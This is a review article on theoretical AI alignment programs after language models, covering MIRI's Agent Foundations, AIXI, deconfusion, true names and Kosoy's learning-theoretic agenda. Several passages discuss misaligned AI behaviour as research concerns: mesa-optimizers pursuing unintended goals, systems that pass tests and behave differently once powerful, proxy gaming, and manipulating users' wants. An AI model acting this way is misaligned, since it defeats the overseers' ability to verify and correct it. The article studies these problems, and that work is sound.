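# Theoretical AI alignment research after language models: the programs, their claims to relevance, and how they were judged

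## What theoretical alignment research is and what language models changed

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its abilities against people's intentions, values or norms. It leaves open whether the intentions that count are a developer's, a user's or a whole society's.

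Theoretical alignment researchers look for definitions, theorems or a scientific theory that could be used to argue that a system is safe, without relying only on tests of that system. In empirical-first alignment, researchers find and fix problems in current models by experiment, then apply the methods to the next models. Part of the case for theory is that a capable system might behave well during a safety test because it is being tested. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) concludes that a clean result would then be weak evidence. Most of the theoretical programs took shape before large language models became the leading form of AI, and the researchers in each had to work out what those models meant for their program.

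### Networks, training and belief

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Text or pixels go in as numbers, pass through layers of simple units, and come out as a prediction. The parameters mostly set how strongly one unit affects another, and a large network has billions of them. Nobody chooses their values by hand. Training starts from random values, measures how bad the network's predictions are (the training loss), and nudges every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This nudging procedure is called gradient descent.

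A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that came next. The loss on a fragment is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. Pretraining lowers the average loss over an enormous body of text. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

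Developers then refine the result, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises the rest. The reward may come from people. Jan Leike, then co-leader of an alignment team at OpenAI, described to 80,000 Hours a form in which human raters look at several samples and pick the one they prefer. The reward may also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right. A language-model agent is a language model plus software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps.

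Theorists tend to describe learning in a different vocabulary, that of Bayesian probability. A learner begins with a set of hypotheses and a prior, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. After seeing data $D$, it moves to a posterior:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Suppose a learner assigns a 90% probability to a coin being fair and 10% to its having two heads, and then sees five heads in a row. A fair coin had a 1 in 32 chance of producing that run and a two-headed coin was certain to, so the posterior for two heads rises to about 78%. Updating this way works well as long as the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. If the coin is actually bent and lands heads 70% of the time, the first tail rules out two heads, and the learner becomes certain that the coin is fair, which no amount of further data will correct.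 The same problem can arise when the hypotheses are computer programs or the parameter settings of a neural network.

### The designed agent

Before about 2020, the centre of theoretical alignment work was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, believing that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 its main work was Agent Foundations, an attempt to define concepts such as agency, goals and optimization in exact mathematical terms.

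The ideal agent in this literature is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is a reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. At each step it takes an action $a$ and receives a percept $e$, made up of an observation and a reward $r$. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be generating those percepts, and its prior favours short programs: a program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a 10-bit program starts with about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. With $m$ as the final step, its choice at time $t$ is

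$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,(r_t + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easier to follow from right to left. The last sum adds up the weight of every program that, run on a universal computer $U$ with this sequence of actions as input, outputs exactly this sequence of percepts. The bracket is the total reward from now to the end. The alternating maxima and sums represent planning, in which AIXI chooses its best action at each step and averages over the percepts that might follow. No real computer can run AIXI, but it is useful as a definition exact enough to prove theorems about and to compare real agents with.

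AIXI also shows the kind of agent that alignment theorists of the time worried about. It has an explicit goal, to maximize total reward, and one can replace that goal without changing how the agent predicts and plans. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who later used AIXI as one of the starting points for her own program, told the interviewer Will Petillo that the danger became real to her once she could write values as a utility function and an agent as an optimizer of it. She saw no mathematical reason for the optimizer to care about people. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, summarized the resulting engineering question as how to make an agent keep pursuing the goals its designers gave it.

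AIXI stands outside the world it acts on, a flaw that set much of MIRI's agenda. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents "dualistic", since they are larger than their environment and made of different stuff. A real agent is smaller than the world, is made of the same material, and may meet copies of itself. Demski and Garrabrant divided the resulting difficulties into four: how an agent should choose when it is part of what it reasons about, how it can model a world bigger than its own memory, how it can hand its goals to a successor, and how it can keep its parts from working against one another. When two AIXIs share a world, each faces an environment that contains AIXI, which is too complex to belong to its own set of hypotheses. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, any guarantee that assumes the true environment is in that set then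 stops applying.

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) described the aim of working on these puzzles as deconfusion, or getting concepts clear enough that later developers could see the problem properly. MIRI did not expect to turn the solutions directly into a product. But the update also described a second line of work, begun in 2017, that included a search for a replacement for gradient descent that would be transparent from the start. MIRI thought that systems built on the principles of the day would be too opaque to align, so it still hoped that someone would design the AI's mind.

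Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, later distinguished two goals that this work had conflated. One is to develop a theory good enough to build some advanced system that its makers understand. The other is to develop a theory good enough to predict roughly what any advanced system will do, whoever built it and however opaque its internals are. Rice and Manheim compare this to the difference between "there exists" and "for all" in logic.

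### What language models changed

Language models undermined the first of those ambitions the most. Companies built systems that could write essays, hold conversations and produce working code by training neural networks to predict text. This training required no theory of agency, and nobody can point to a place in the finished network where its goal is written. A proof that some safe design exists helps little if developers are building a different kind of system.

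The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* challenged theoretical work on the grounds that "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical", often through hacks and intuition, and its author expected alignment to go the same way. Language models also gave experimenters something to work on, since a researcher with access to a network can run it on any input, read its intermediate calculations, change its parameters and train it again on different data. And models seemed to learn some of what theorists had expected to be hard without anyone specifically training them to. Leike told 80,000 Hours that language models "know so much about humans", which he counted as good news for alignment.

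Kosoy accepted that learning from human text helps, but doubted that it helps enough. In her account, language models imitate people, and an AI strong enough to defend against dangerous AIs would have to plan and model the world far better than any person does. Those abilities lie well outside the data the model learned to imitate from, and nobody knows whether its good behaviour would carry over. Her description fits a purely pretrained model better than a recent one. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. Reinforcement learning makes reward relevant again, along with some of the old questions about agents and goals, although nobody designed these systems in the AIXI sense.

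Language models were only part of the reason MIRI stopped making theory its main work. In December 2020, two years before ChatGPT, its then director Nate Soares wrote that the newer, engineering-heavy research it had pushed since 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it central. The larger change came in 2023, when MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research and began to argue for an international halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll of most of its researchers that autumn, the median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human breadth. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes the change to growing pessimism about humanity solving alignment in time. By that summer MIRI had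 eliminated its Agent Foundations team, as Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). MIRI moved away from theory mostly because it thought too little time remained, though it also conceded that the whole field, itself included, had made little progress relative to what the problem requires.

Kosoy continued her theoretical work, partly because she expected AI that could threaten humanity's existence to be several decades away, and so saw more time for theory than MIRI did. Regardless of that estimate, she argues that if policy delays dangerous AI, people will need a way to use the extra time, and she thinks a foundational theory is the most important thing they could produce. She keeps deep learning, the family of methods behind today's networks, out of the centre of her program because no one yet understands it mathematically, because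 different algorithms may lead to AGI, and because she wants a theory that covers humans too. Work on AIXI has also continued. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) analyses a variant that treats its own actions as part of what its hypotheses must explain.

Other groups made the trained network the object of their theory. Timaeus, a nonprofit that started in 2023, applies singular learning theory, the mathematics of statistical models in which many parameter settings compute the same function, to networks as they train. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked for similar work in *The Alignment Project*, which offers grants of up to £1 million. Training runs with identical architectures can produce quite different solutions, some that memorize and others that generalize, and AISI asked which measurable quantities distinguish them. In 2026, researchers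 from both organizations founded Resolution with $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Its founders wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. They had a reason to say so, since they were arguing for a new and larger organization, but several of them came from the groups they were judging.

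None of the main lines of work died out. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists ten outputs that year for agent foundations, ten for natural abstractions, six for Kosoy's agenda and fourteen for the study of learning dynamics, which includes Timaeus's field. The counts are rough because the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. For scale, they guess that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly inside AI companies, work on adjusting models' outputs after the fact.

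The programs make four different claims to be relevant to systems like these:

- Until researchers can say what words like "goal" and "optimization" mean without contradicting themselves, they cannot state what an aligned system would be.
- A mathematical theory of agents could yield proofs about how an agent of a given kind will behave, including in situations where nobody has tested it.
- The world has a structure that any capable mind must learn, so people could hope to find familiar concepts inside an unfamiliar network.
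- A science of training would let developers predict from the data and the training procedure what sort of network they will get, and intervene before it forms.

Rice and Manheim's catalogue of arguments for MIRI's agenda includes versions of the claims about concepts and about agents, but not of the other two, which other programs brought into the field.

| Year | Program or organization | Event |
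|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Learning-theoretic agenda | Kosoy publishes her program for a mathematical theory of agents |
| 2018 | MIRI | Describes its new software-based research alongside Agent Foundations |
| 2019 | Causal influence diagrams | DeepMind researchers publish a way to read an agent's incentives from a graph of its decisions |
| 2020 | Infra-Bayesianism | Kosoy and Alexander Appel publish a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses leave out the truth |
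| 2020 | MIRI | Soares judges the 2017 research push to have largely failed |
| 2021 | Natural abstractions | John Wentworth starts a project to test whether different minds form the same concepts |
| 2022 | Refine | The company Conjecture runs a small fellowship for new conceptual researchers |
| 2023 | Timaeus | Begins work on singular learning theory and developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms during training |
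| 2023 | MIRI | Puts policy and communication ahead of research |
| 2024 | MIRI | Eliminates its Agent Foundations team |
| 2025 | UK AISI | Opens the Alignment Project to applicants |
| 2026 | Resolution | Launches in June under the name Sequent |

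## The argument that concepts must be clarified first

MIRI's 2018 update said that deconfusion makes it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Its example was infinity. In 1700 even the best mathematicians could not explain how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, or what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides. Georg Cantor later defined two collections as the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. If someone adds eight items to the front of an endless list, every old item moves down eight places, and the new list still pairs off with the old one. Under this definition, subtracting infinity has no single answer, so one cannot conclude that 8 equals 0. A student can now learn this without Cantor's mathematical ability. MIRI hoped for concepts of alignment that people could pass on in the same way.

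LessWrong's *Deconfusion*, a topic page on the forum where much of this discussion takes place, notes that the word is also used more broadly, in any field. It lists two 2021 posts by Adam Shimi, who later ran the Refine fellowship. In the broader use, people clarify a concept for some purpose, and the purpose determines how exact they need to be. Writing a concept into a program requires a formal definition, but a good list of examples is often enough for discussing a risk.

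As a reason to do theory before experiments, deconfusion depends on four premises:

- Researchers currently pose the questions of alignment in confused terms.
- Experiments designed in those terms will mislead them.
- They can clarify the terms before they have anything to measure.
- The clarified concepts will apply to whatever AI developers build.

### Are the questions confused?

MIRI's best example concerns game-playing programs. Nobody worries that a Go program will take over the world, however much computing power it has, apparently because it reasons about a board and not about the real world. But it is hard to say what "reasoning about the real world" means. It can't require a correct physical description of the universe, since ancient people reasoned well without one. It may mean building a small model of all of reality, but that doesn't explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of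 a forest full of spirits counts and a chessboard does not. Nate Soares, under whose name the update appeared, had no answer and suspected that the questions were confused.

Mesa-optimization is a case where clarification helped. MIRI had long compared training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control. In its 2018 fundraiser, MIRI announced a paper on this problem, which Evan Hubinger and four co-authors published in 2019. They called a trained system that does its own optimizing a mesa-optimizer. The concept divides a vague worry about AI doing the wrong thing into two questions: whether the developers trained for the right objective, and whether the trained system pursues that objective or a different one that scored equally well in training. Better human ratings help with the first problem but may not help with the second.

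The concept also assumes that the trained system has an objective of its own. A network might instead behave badly in a new situation because of many learned habits that don't add up to a goal. The distinction between the two failures would still be useful, but researchers looking for a hidden objective might find none.

### Do confused experiments mislead?

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares (2023) gives the example of people who took GPT-4's good answers to moral questions as an encouraging sign for alignment. He points out that such answers mostly show that a model can predict what people would say or want to hear. An experimenter who has not distinguished knowing what people value from acting on those values could ask a model many such questions and learn little about alignment.

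A commenter on the essay replied with the history of the Wright brothers. They began with the published aerodynamics of their day, found that much of it was wrong, and corrected it with data from their own experiments while they improved their gliders. The comparison is fair, but everyone can see when a glider lacks lift. Confused experiments are much more dangerous if the mistakes stay hidden, and Soares is worried about a system that passes every test in the laboratory and behaves differently once it has real power.

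### Can clarification come before measurement?

Alex Altair, an agent foundations researcher, strongly supports clarifying concepts first in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025). Altair describes the work as reading mathematics, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt that the next step was an experiment. Altair's model is the theory of computation. In 1936, Alan Turing worked out what machines can and cannot compute, and Altair doubts that experiments resolved any of the problems Turing met along the way. Researchers also developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer. Altair accepts that people need some experience of a subject first, and doubts that Archimedes could have discovered computability theory. But Altair thinks a lifetime among humans is enough experience of agents.

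A critic replied that computation may be unusually easy to formalize. Attempts to formalize many other intuitive ideas have all failed, the critic argued, and comparing agency to computation assumes that agency is one of the easy cases.

Logical induction, one of MIRI's successes, is an example of clarifying a concept without measurement. It is a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or disproving them, such as a claim about a very distant digit of pi. MIRI valued it because a few years earlier nobody could write down any such theory. MIRI also acknowledged that machine learning researchers had no use for it, and that outsiders had to judge such progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

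### Will the concepts apply to whatever AI is built?

Goodhart's Law, a concept from 1970s economics, has carried over well to language models. It holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Language-model developers often train on a learned stand-in for human judgement. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found the expected pattern in such a setting in 2023. As training raised the stand-in's score, true quality first rose and then fell.

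The formal definition of an agent has done less well. Theorists commonly treated an agent as something that maximizes expected utility, partly because of "coherence theorems". Roughly, under these theorems, a system must be maximizing some utility function if nobody can drain it of money through a series of trades. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth recalls looking for the utility function of a financial market and instead finding a result in economics that even an ideal market, which nobody can exploit, need not have one.

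A market of two traders, Ann and Bob, shows how this can happen. Suppose nothing changes unless both agree, and neither can pay the other to agree. Option A is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Bob, option B is worth 1 and 3, and option C is worth 4 and 2. The market will not move from A to B, because Ann refuses, or from B to A, because Bob refuses. If the market had a utility function, A and B would therefore have to be equally good. The market will move from A to C, since both gain, so C would have to be better than A and therefore better than B. But Bob refuses to move from B to C. No utility function fits these choices, yet nobody can exploit the market through a series of trades, because each trader blocks any change that would leave them worse off.

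### The search for "true names"

In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), Wentworth goes beyond the call for clearer concepts and argues that some of them have to be exactly right. He starts with the obvious plan of having people label outcomes as good or bad and training an AI to pursue the good ones. People will sometimes label bad outcomes as good, and the AI may learn a goal that matches the labels only in training. Both problems, though they look minor at first, become serious when a powerful system optimizes hard, as in the story of the Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded quantity and huge, useless ones when they rewarded weight.

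Wentworth denies that every measure must fail like this. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio, and design it so that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal one. If the internal signal $X$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the device leaks $Y = X^2$, the correlation is zero because the positive and negative cases cancel. But an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows the internal signal exactly. The right quantity is mutual information:

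$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The mutual information here is 0.92 bits. It is zero only if $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y)$ for every pair of values, in which case the leaked signal is useless to any eavesdropper, however clever. Wentworth calls a definition that holds up against clever attempts to get around it a "true name", and thinks alignment needs true names for human values, or for substitutes such as an AI's willingness to accept correction.

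This search soon leads to questions about agency. To formalize the statement that Alice wants an apple, one might give Alice a utility function. Its inputs come from Alice's model of the world, and something has to connect the apple in that model to an actual apple. Wentworth compares this to physics, where people trust the definition of force because force relates reliably to mass and acceleration. In his own work on natural latents, he tries to find the true name of abstraction.

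A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* objected that nobody can confirm that mutual information is zero. If two independent fair coins both happen to land heads, heads, tails, the estimate from those three flips is again 0.92 bits, although the true value is zero. Wentworth replied that small errors are harmless if they stay small everywhere. Let $u$ be the true utility and $\hat{u}$ a proxy that is never off by more than $\varepsilon$. If $x^*$ is the best option and $\hat{x}$ is the one that maximizes the proxy, then

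$$u(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; \hat{u}(\hat{x}) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat{u}(x^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; u(x^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

So the loss is at most $2\varepsilon$. This bound answers the objection about exactness. But Goodhart problems arise when a proxy is close to the truth in familiar situations and far from it elsewhere, so someone still has to show that the error stays small in situations nobody has sampled. Wentworth answered that engineers can design a system to have almost no leakage, just as programmers can write software that avoids infinite loops even though no general test for them exists. That works for a device whose parts somebody chose, unlike those of a trained network.

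Neth also shows that an incomplete proxy does not always do harm. In one example, the true value is $x + y$, say happiness plus beauty, and limited resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, with neither quantity below zero. Maximizing happiness alone drives beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25. Total value then falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if it starts at (2, 2). The outcome depends on the starting point and on how much harm neglecting the missing feature can do, so Wentworth's premise that poor proxies break down under pressure holds only under certain conditions. An AI that could push the neglected features very low would be more likely to meet those conditions.

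One can also value deconfusion without believing in true names. In a 2018 passage that Rice and Manheim reprint, Abram Demski doubted that there was a true rationality or decision theory "out there in the world". He worked on the subject because he was still confused, and he thought AI safety was fairly hopeless while he remained confused. This position is easier to defend than Wentworth's, but it offers less. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Rice and Manheim cite, argues that an imprecise theory can't support the several steps between a concept and a working system.

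### Objections from the deep-learning era

The most direct objection is that the old concepts describe the wrong kind of machine. Unlike AIXI, a language model has no separate goal that one could swap for another. Its decision-making and its model of the world are mixed together in the same parameters, and nobody has found a short description of how it decides. According to Rice and Manheim, Paul Christiano expected the details of good reasoning to be messy in any case, which would leave no neat theory to find.

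Altair responds that current models do not display powerful agency, the phenomenon in question. A commenter in *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* adds that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Altair's critic finds this unconvincing, because humans and today's models are both at least partly agentic, and sees no reason to trust a theory of agency about the first dangerous systems if it can't explain anything about either. The critic's argument is stronger. Altair cites cosmology as a science that succeeded without being able to intervene in its subject, but cosmologists constantly check their theories against observations. Altair's defence also gets weaker as developers train models to plan and act over many steps.

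Another complaint is that the field has no outside measure of progress. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026) says that none of the field's results make its goal feel closer. But its author sees no principled proof that the goal is unreachable, and would welcome either a proof or any new directions that looking for one might suggest. A wiki page on *Deconfusion* from the research group Dovetail concedes that researchers have not yet found the formal definitions they expected, because they are still too confused. Altair's critic blamed the method, arguing that most elegant mathematics never describes anything real and that people remember the exceptions. Another commenter replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that thought experiments gave science Galileo's relativity and Szilard's answer to Maxwell's demon. The critic answered that scientists then tested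 such ideas and discarded many of them.

Researchers can also settle some confusions by observing language models. How far a model behaves like an agent, and in which respects, is partly a question of fact. In the market example, Wentworth learned something about agency by checking a definition against a real kind of system. This is evidence against Altair's belief that the field already has the facts it needs and lacks only understanding. Richard Ngo argued in 2020, as Rice and Manheim record, that machine learning safety research also clarifies concepts. If so, clarification matters but need not come first. Nguyen (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes a similar position, listing three kinds of rigor that AI needs: conceptual rigor, scientific understanding and reliable performance.

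Some researchers still want the definitions for practical reasons. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Steven Byrnes looks for a way to motivate an AI that he can reason about more confidently. He wants a definition of manipulation that an AI could not game and that would still hold if the AI's understanding of the world changed greatly. Experiments on current models can supply examples of manipulation, but for his purposes the definition must also work beyond them.

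### What would count as success

Wentworth proposes testing a definition by showing, through both proof and experiment, that anything that fits it also has the other properties people expect of the concept. For "goal", this might mean that two teams independently examine the same unfamiliar network, agree on its goal, and correctly predict what it will do in situations unlike its training. MIRI suggested a narrower target, a loophole-free upper limit on how much optimization is happening inside a system. It also expected good concepts to spread, as James Clerk Maxwell's equations did after he condensed hundreds of pages of Michael Faraday's notes into a few lines. The concept of mesa-optimization has spread this way among alignment researchers, but no definition of "goal" or "agent" has yet passed Wentworth's test on a large trained network.

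## The argument for a mathematical theory of agents

Vanessa Kosoy wants her learning-theoretic agenda to produce a complete theory of agents. She judges a definition of "goal" or "agent" by the theory it leads to, rather than trying to perfect the definition on its own. She uses "agent" to mean a system that builds sophisticated models of the world and uses them to plan toward its goals. She starts from AIXI, asks what it lacks, and looks for the missing pieces in learning theory, the study of how much data and computation a learner needs.

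### Three reasons for a theory

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy argues that a theory would reduce the question of safety to a set of assumptions that people can check. Her example is cryptography, where researchers can prove that if nobody can efficiently reverse a certain mathematical function, then nobody can break a given protocol. The proof covers every attack within the mathematical model, including those nobody has thought of. Someone still has to check that the assumptions hold in the real system, since a secure protocol won't protect a person with an easily guessed password. Alignment theorists are a long way from this position, because nobody has evidence for any assumption about human values comparable to the strong evidence cryptographers have for their unproved assumptions.

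Kosoy also argues that no one can tell from data alone how results will extrapolate to new domains, scales and algorithms. She told Petillo that a measured trend can hold until the system enters a completely different regime. She compares this to climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. If scientists had only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, people could argue forever about the cause.

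Her remaining reason is that she expects a theory of agents to help AI designers reason better, even if nobody ever calculates anything with it. Similarly, an engineer who knows the concepts of heat, work and entropy reasons better about engines, even informally.

### Missing or misaligned

People often ask Kosoy what a particular piece of her mathematics has to do with alignment. She answers that every fundamental question about agency matters. If an AI lacks some aspect of agency that nobody understands, she argues, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from dangerous AIs. If it has that aspect, nobody understands why or how, and the AI is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target and an unexplained phenomenon is likely to make the designers miss it.

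Kosoy's argument that a weak AI would not be enough depends on her view that an aligned AI must serve as a defence against other AIs. If governments could keep dangerous AI from being built, a weaker system would be good enough. She thinks a lasting defence without very powerful AI would probably be harder to achieve than alignment itself.

The other half of the dilemma is less convincing as a general rule. It holds only if every gap in understanding is likely to affect what the AI aims at. That is plausible for gaps in understanding how an agent extends its goals to new situations, but much less so for gaps in understanding how it stores facts. Kosoy's own plan allows for some gaps, since she would accept a final system only loosely based on the formal model if the theory gave a convincing argument that the differences didn't matter. So the dilemma is a good reason to study how agents acquire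 and generalize goals, but it doesn't show that every open question about agency must be answered first.

### What AIXI leaves out

The most obvious problem is computation. Some of the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses never finish running. Learning theorists have efficient algorithms for Markov decision processes, which are environments with a fixed list of states where the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. But the list has to be short, and a world of 30 objects, each of which can be in two conditions, has more than a billion states. Kosoy wants what she calls a frugal universal prior, one that favours simple hypotheses, is rich enough to describe the real world, and still allows efficient learning and planning.

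AIXI also lacks a guarantee about the world it is actually in. By definition it does as well as possible on average over a huge collection of imaginary universes, but people live in only one. Kosoy wants a bound on regret, the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy for its actual environment. For a policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ over $T$ steps,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\mu(\pi,T) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

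If an agent's regret per step shrinks to zero in every environment in some class, the agent can learn any environment in that class. Kosoy suspects that people satisfy some guarantee of this kind, because evolution selected them for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets.

Irreversible mistakes, or "traps", rule out such guarantees. In Kosoy's example there are two possible environments. In one, action A leads permanently to a good state and action B to a bad one, and in the other the results are reversed. Suppose the good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state 0, and the agent chooses A with probability $p$. Its expected regret over $T$ steps is $(1-p)T$ in the first environment and $pT$ in the second, so in at least one of them this is at least $T/2$. More experience can't help, because the agent can learn which environment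 it is in only by making the irreversible choice. An agent that considers the two environments equally likely is Bayes-optimal whichever action it takes, so Bayes-optimality doesn't guarantee that it reaches the good state.

One of Kosoy's earlier results uses human help to avoid traps. The AI and a person have the same actions available, and the AI can hand any decision to the person. If the person never steps into a trap and at least sometimes takes the best action, the AI can learn to do well by keeping to actions it is fairly confident the person might take. Avoiding traps therefore depends on assumptions about the person, which researchers can examine and try to weaken.

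Even without traps, learning can be extremely slow. Suppose a terminal gives a reward only after the agent enters a 20-bit password, and makes the agent start again after each wrong attempt. An agent that knew the password could enter it in 20 keystrokes, but one that had to guess would need about half a million attempts on average. A useful regret bound therefore can't depend only on how much there is to learn and how quickly an agent can move between states. Kosoy proposes treating a random password as a matter of chance rather than as something a good learner should discover.

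These guarantees also lapse when the true environment is missing from the agent's hypotheses, and infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy's response to that problem.

Another difficulty is that AIXI's reward is part of what it observes, whereas people care about things they never observe, such as how many others suffer from malaria. One can try to translate such a goal into expected values given the agent's observations, but this averages over possible worlds, and a guarantee about the average may not hold in the actual world. Agents also have different observations, so this translation provides no way to state that two agents want the same thing.

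Finally, AIXI privileges its own viewpoint, because it prefers hypotheses that describe its inputs briefly. Physicists call a theory simple when its equations for particles or fields are short, but equations for the colours falling on one person's retina would be far more complicated. An agent that reasons from its own inputs may give too much credence to the idea that someone is simulating it, and so act to please imaginary simulators. Paul Christiano had described an attack of this kind, and thinking about it led Kosoy to formulate the problem.

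### The conservative metastrategy

Kosoy calls her preferred route from theory to a working system the conservative metastrategy:

1. Stop, as far as possible, all work on AI capabilities outside this process.
2. Develop the theory of agents until it supports alignment proposals with high confidence, leaving results that would directly make AI more capable until as late as possible.
3. Design and run experiments that would do minimal harm if the theory or its assumptions turned out to be wrong.
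4. If the experiments reveal problems, go back to the theory.
5. Otherwise run more ambitious tests, until it is possible to deploy an AI that can defend against dangerous ones.

She thinks a competent civilization would obviously do this, but accepts that this doesn't settle what people should do in our actual civilization. She says the plan fails mainly if someone outside it builds dangerous AI first, and that the theory has a long way to go. The plan depends heavily on the first step, which mathematicians can't carry out. It gives experiments a real role, but only after the theory has determined what to test.

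### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy's candidate alignment proposal is Physicalist Superimitation. A superimitator is given another agent's policy, meaning what that agent would do in every situation, and pursues that agent's goals far more effectively. "Physicalist" refers to her framework for describing a universe by the computations it runs, without giving any observer a special position. A person is one such computation, so the description covers private thoughts as well as outward behaviour.

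For each hypothesis about the universe, the specification calls for finding all the agents in it and then picking out the user by cause and effect. If the AI starts up in a room with one person, who reads its output while it watches them through a camera, the two influence each other more directly than either influences anyone else. The specification discards hypotheses with no user or several. It infers the user's utility function $U$ from the remaining ones, and selects the policy

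$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_h P(h)\,\mathbb{E}_h^\pi\!\left[U_{\mathrm{user}(h)}\right]$$

The formula is based only on the user as they were before the AI began to influence them, so the AI gains nothing by changing what they want. The formula defines a target, but nobody yet has an algorithm that approximates it.

Much of the proposal depends on identifying agents and their goals. One can describe any system, even a rock, as wanting to do exactly what it does. Kosoy proposed a measure that penalizes such explanations. A system scores highly if some goal and set of beliefs explain its behaviour well and take much less information to describe than the behaviour itself. She also conjectured that the behaviour of an ideal agent would essentially determine its goals. Her original version of the conjecture was false, but other versions may be true.

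The proposal also assumes that people have something close to a utility function. Kosoy answers the usual evidence of human irrationality by arguing that people recognize many of their mistakes and then change their behaviour. She adds that asking whether an AI is aligned presupposes that people have fairly definite values. Both are reasonable grounds for starting with a simple model, but neither shows that an AI could use the model to recover those values accurately enough to act on them with great power.

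Another assumption is Kosoy's conjecture that two agents will reach similar conclusions if they reason in the physicalist way, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. This would help to stop the AI from acting on a bizarre hypothesis that the user would reject, but only if people are agents of that kind, and she says it is unclear whether they are. The framework also could not represent negative value for a computation, so the AI would have ignored a user's wish that some computation, such as a suffering mind, not run. Kosoy called this by far the framework's biggest problem and later reported a proposed solution.

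She considers the proposal speculative and the case for a theory of agents much stronger. In a later exchange about the proposal, by then called computational superimitation, she said her group hopes eventually to build a superintelligence this way. The group would first validate the assumptions extensively, in theory and on scaled-down models, and would go ahead only if other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. She also promised to support a global moratorium that would bind her own group.

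### Compositional learning and neural networks

Kosoy told Petillo that her theory could matter to real systems in three ways. Someone might combine it with a future theory of deep learning. It might lead to new algorithms that people understand well enough to use instead of deep learning. Or developers might reason by analogy from simple algorithms that have proofs to complicated ones that don't, as they already do with deep Q-learning, a neural-network version of a simpler method that has a mathematical theory.

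Compositional learning theory could serve either of the first two purposes. It studies how a learner can exploit the fact that the world is made of parts. If the 30 objects in the earlier example change independently, a learner can study 30 two-state systems instead of a table with a billion entries. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her group CORAL, Kosoy suggests that such a theory might explain why deep networks generalize or produce competitive algorithms with strong guarantees.

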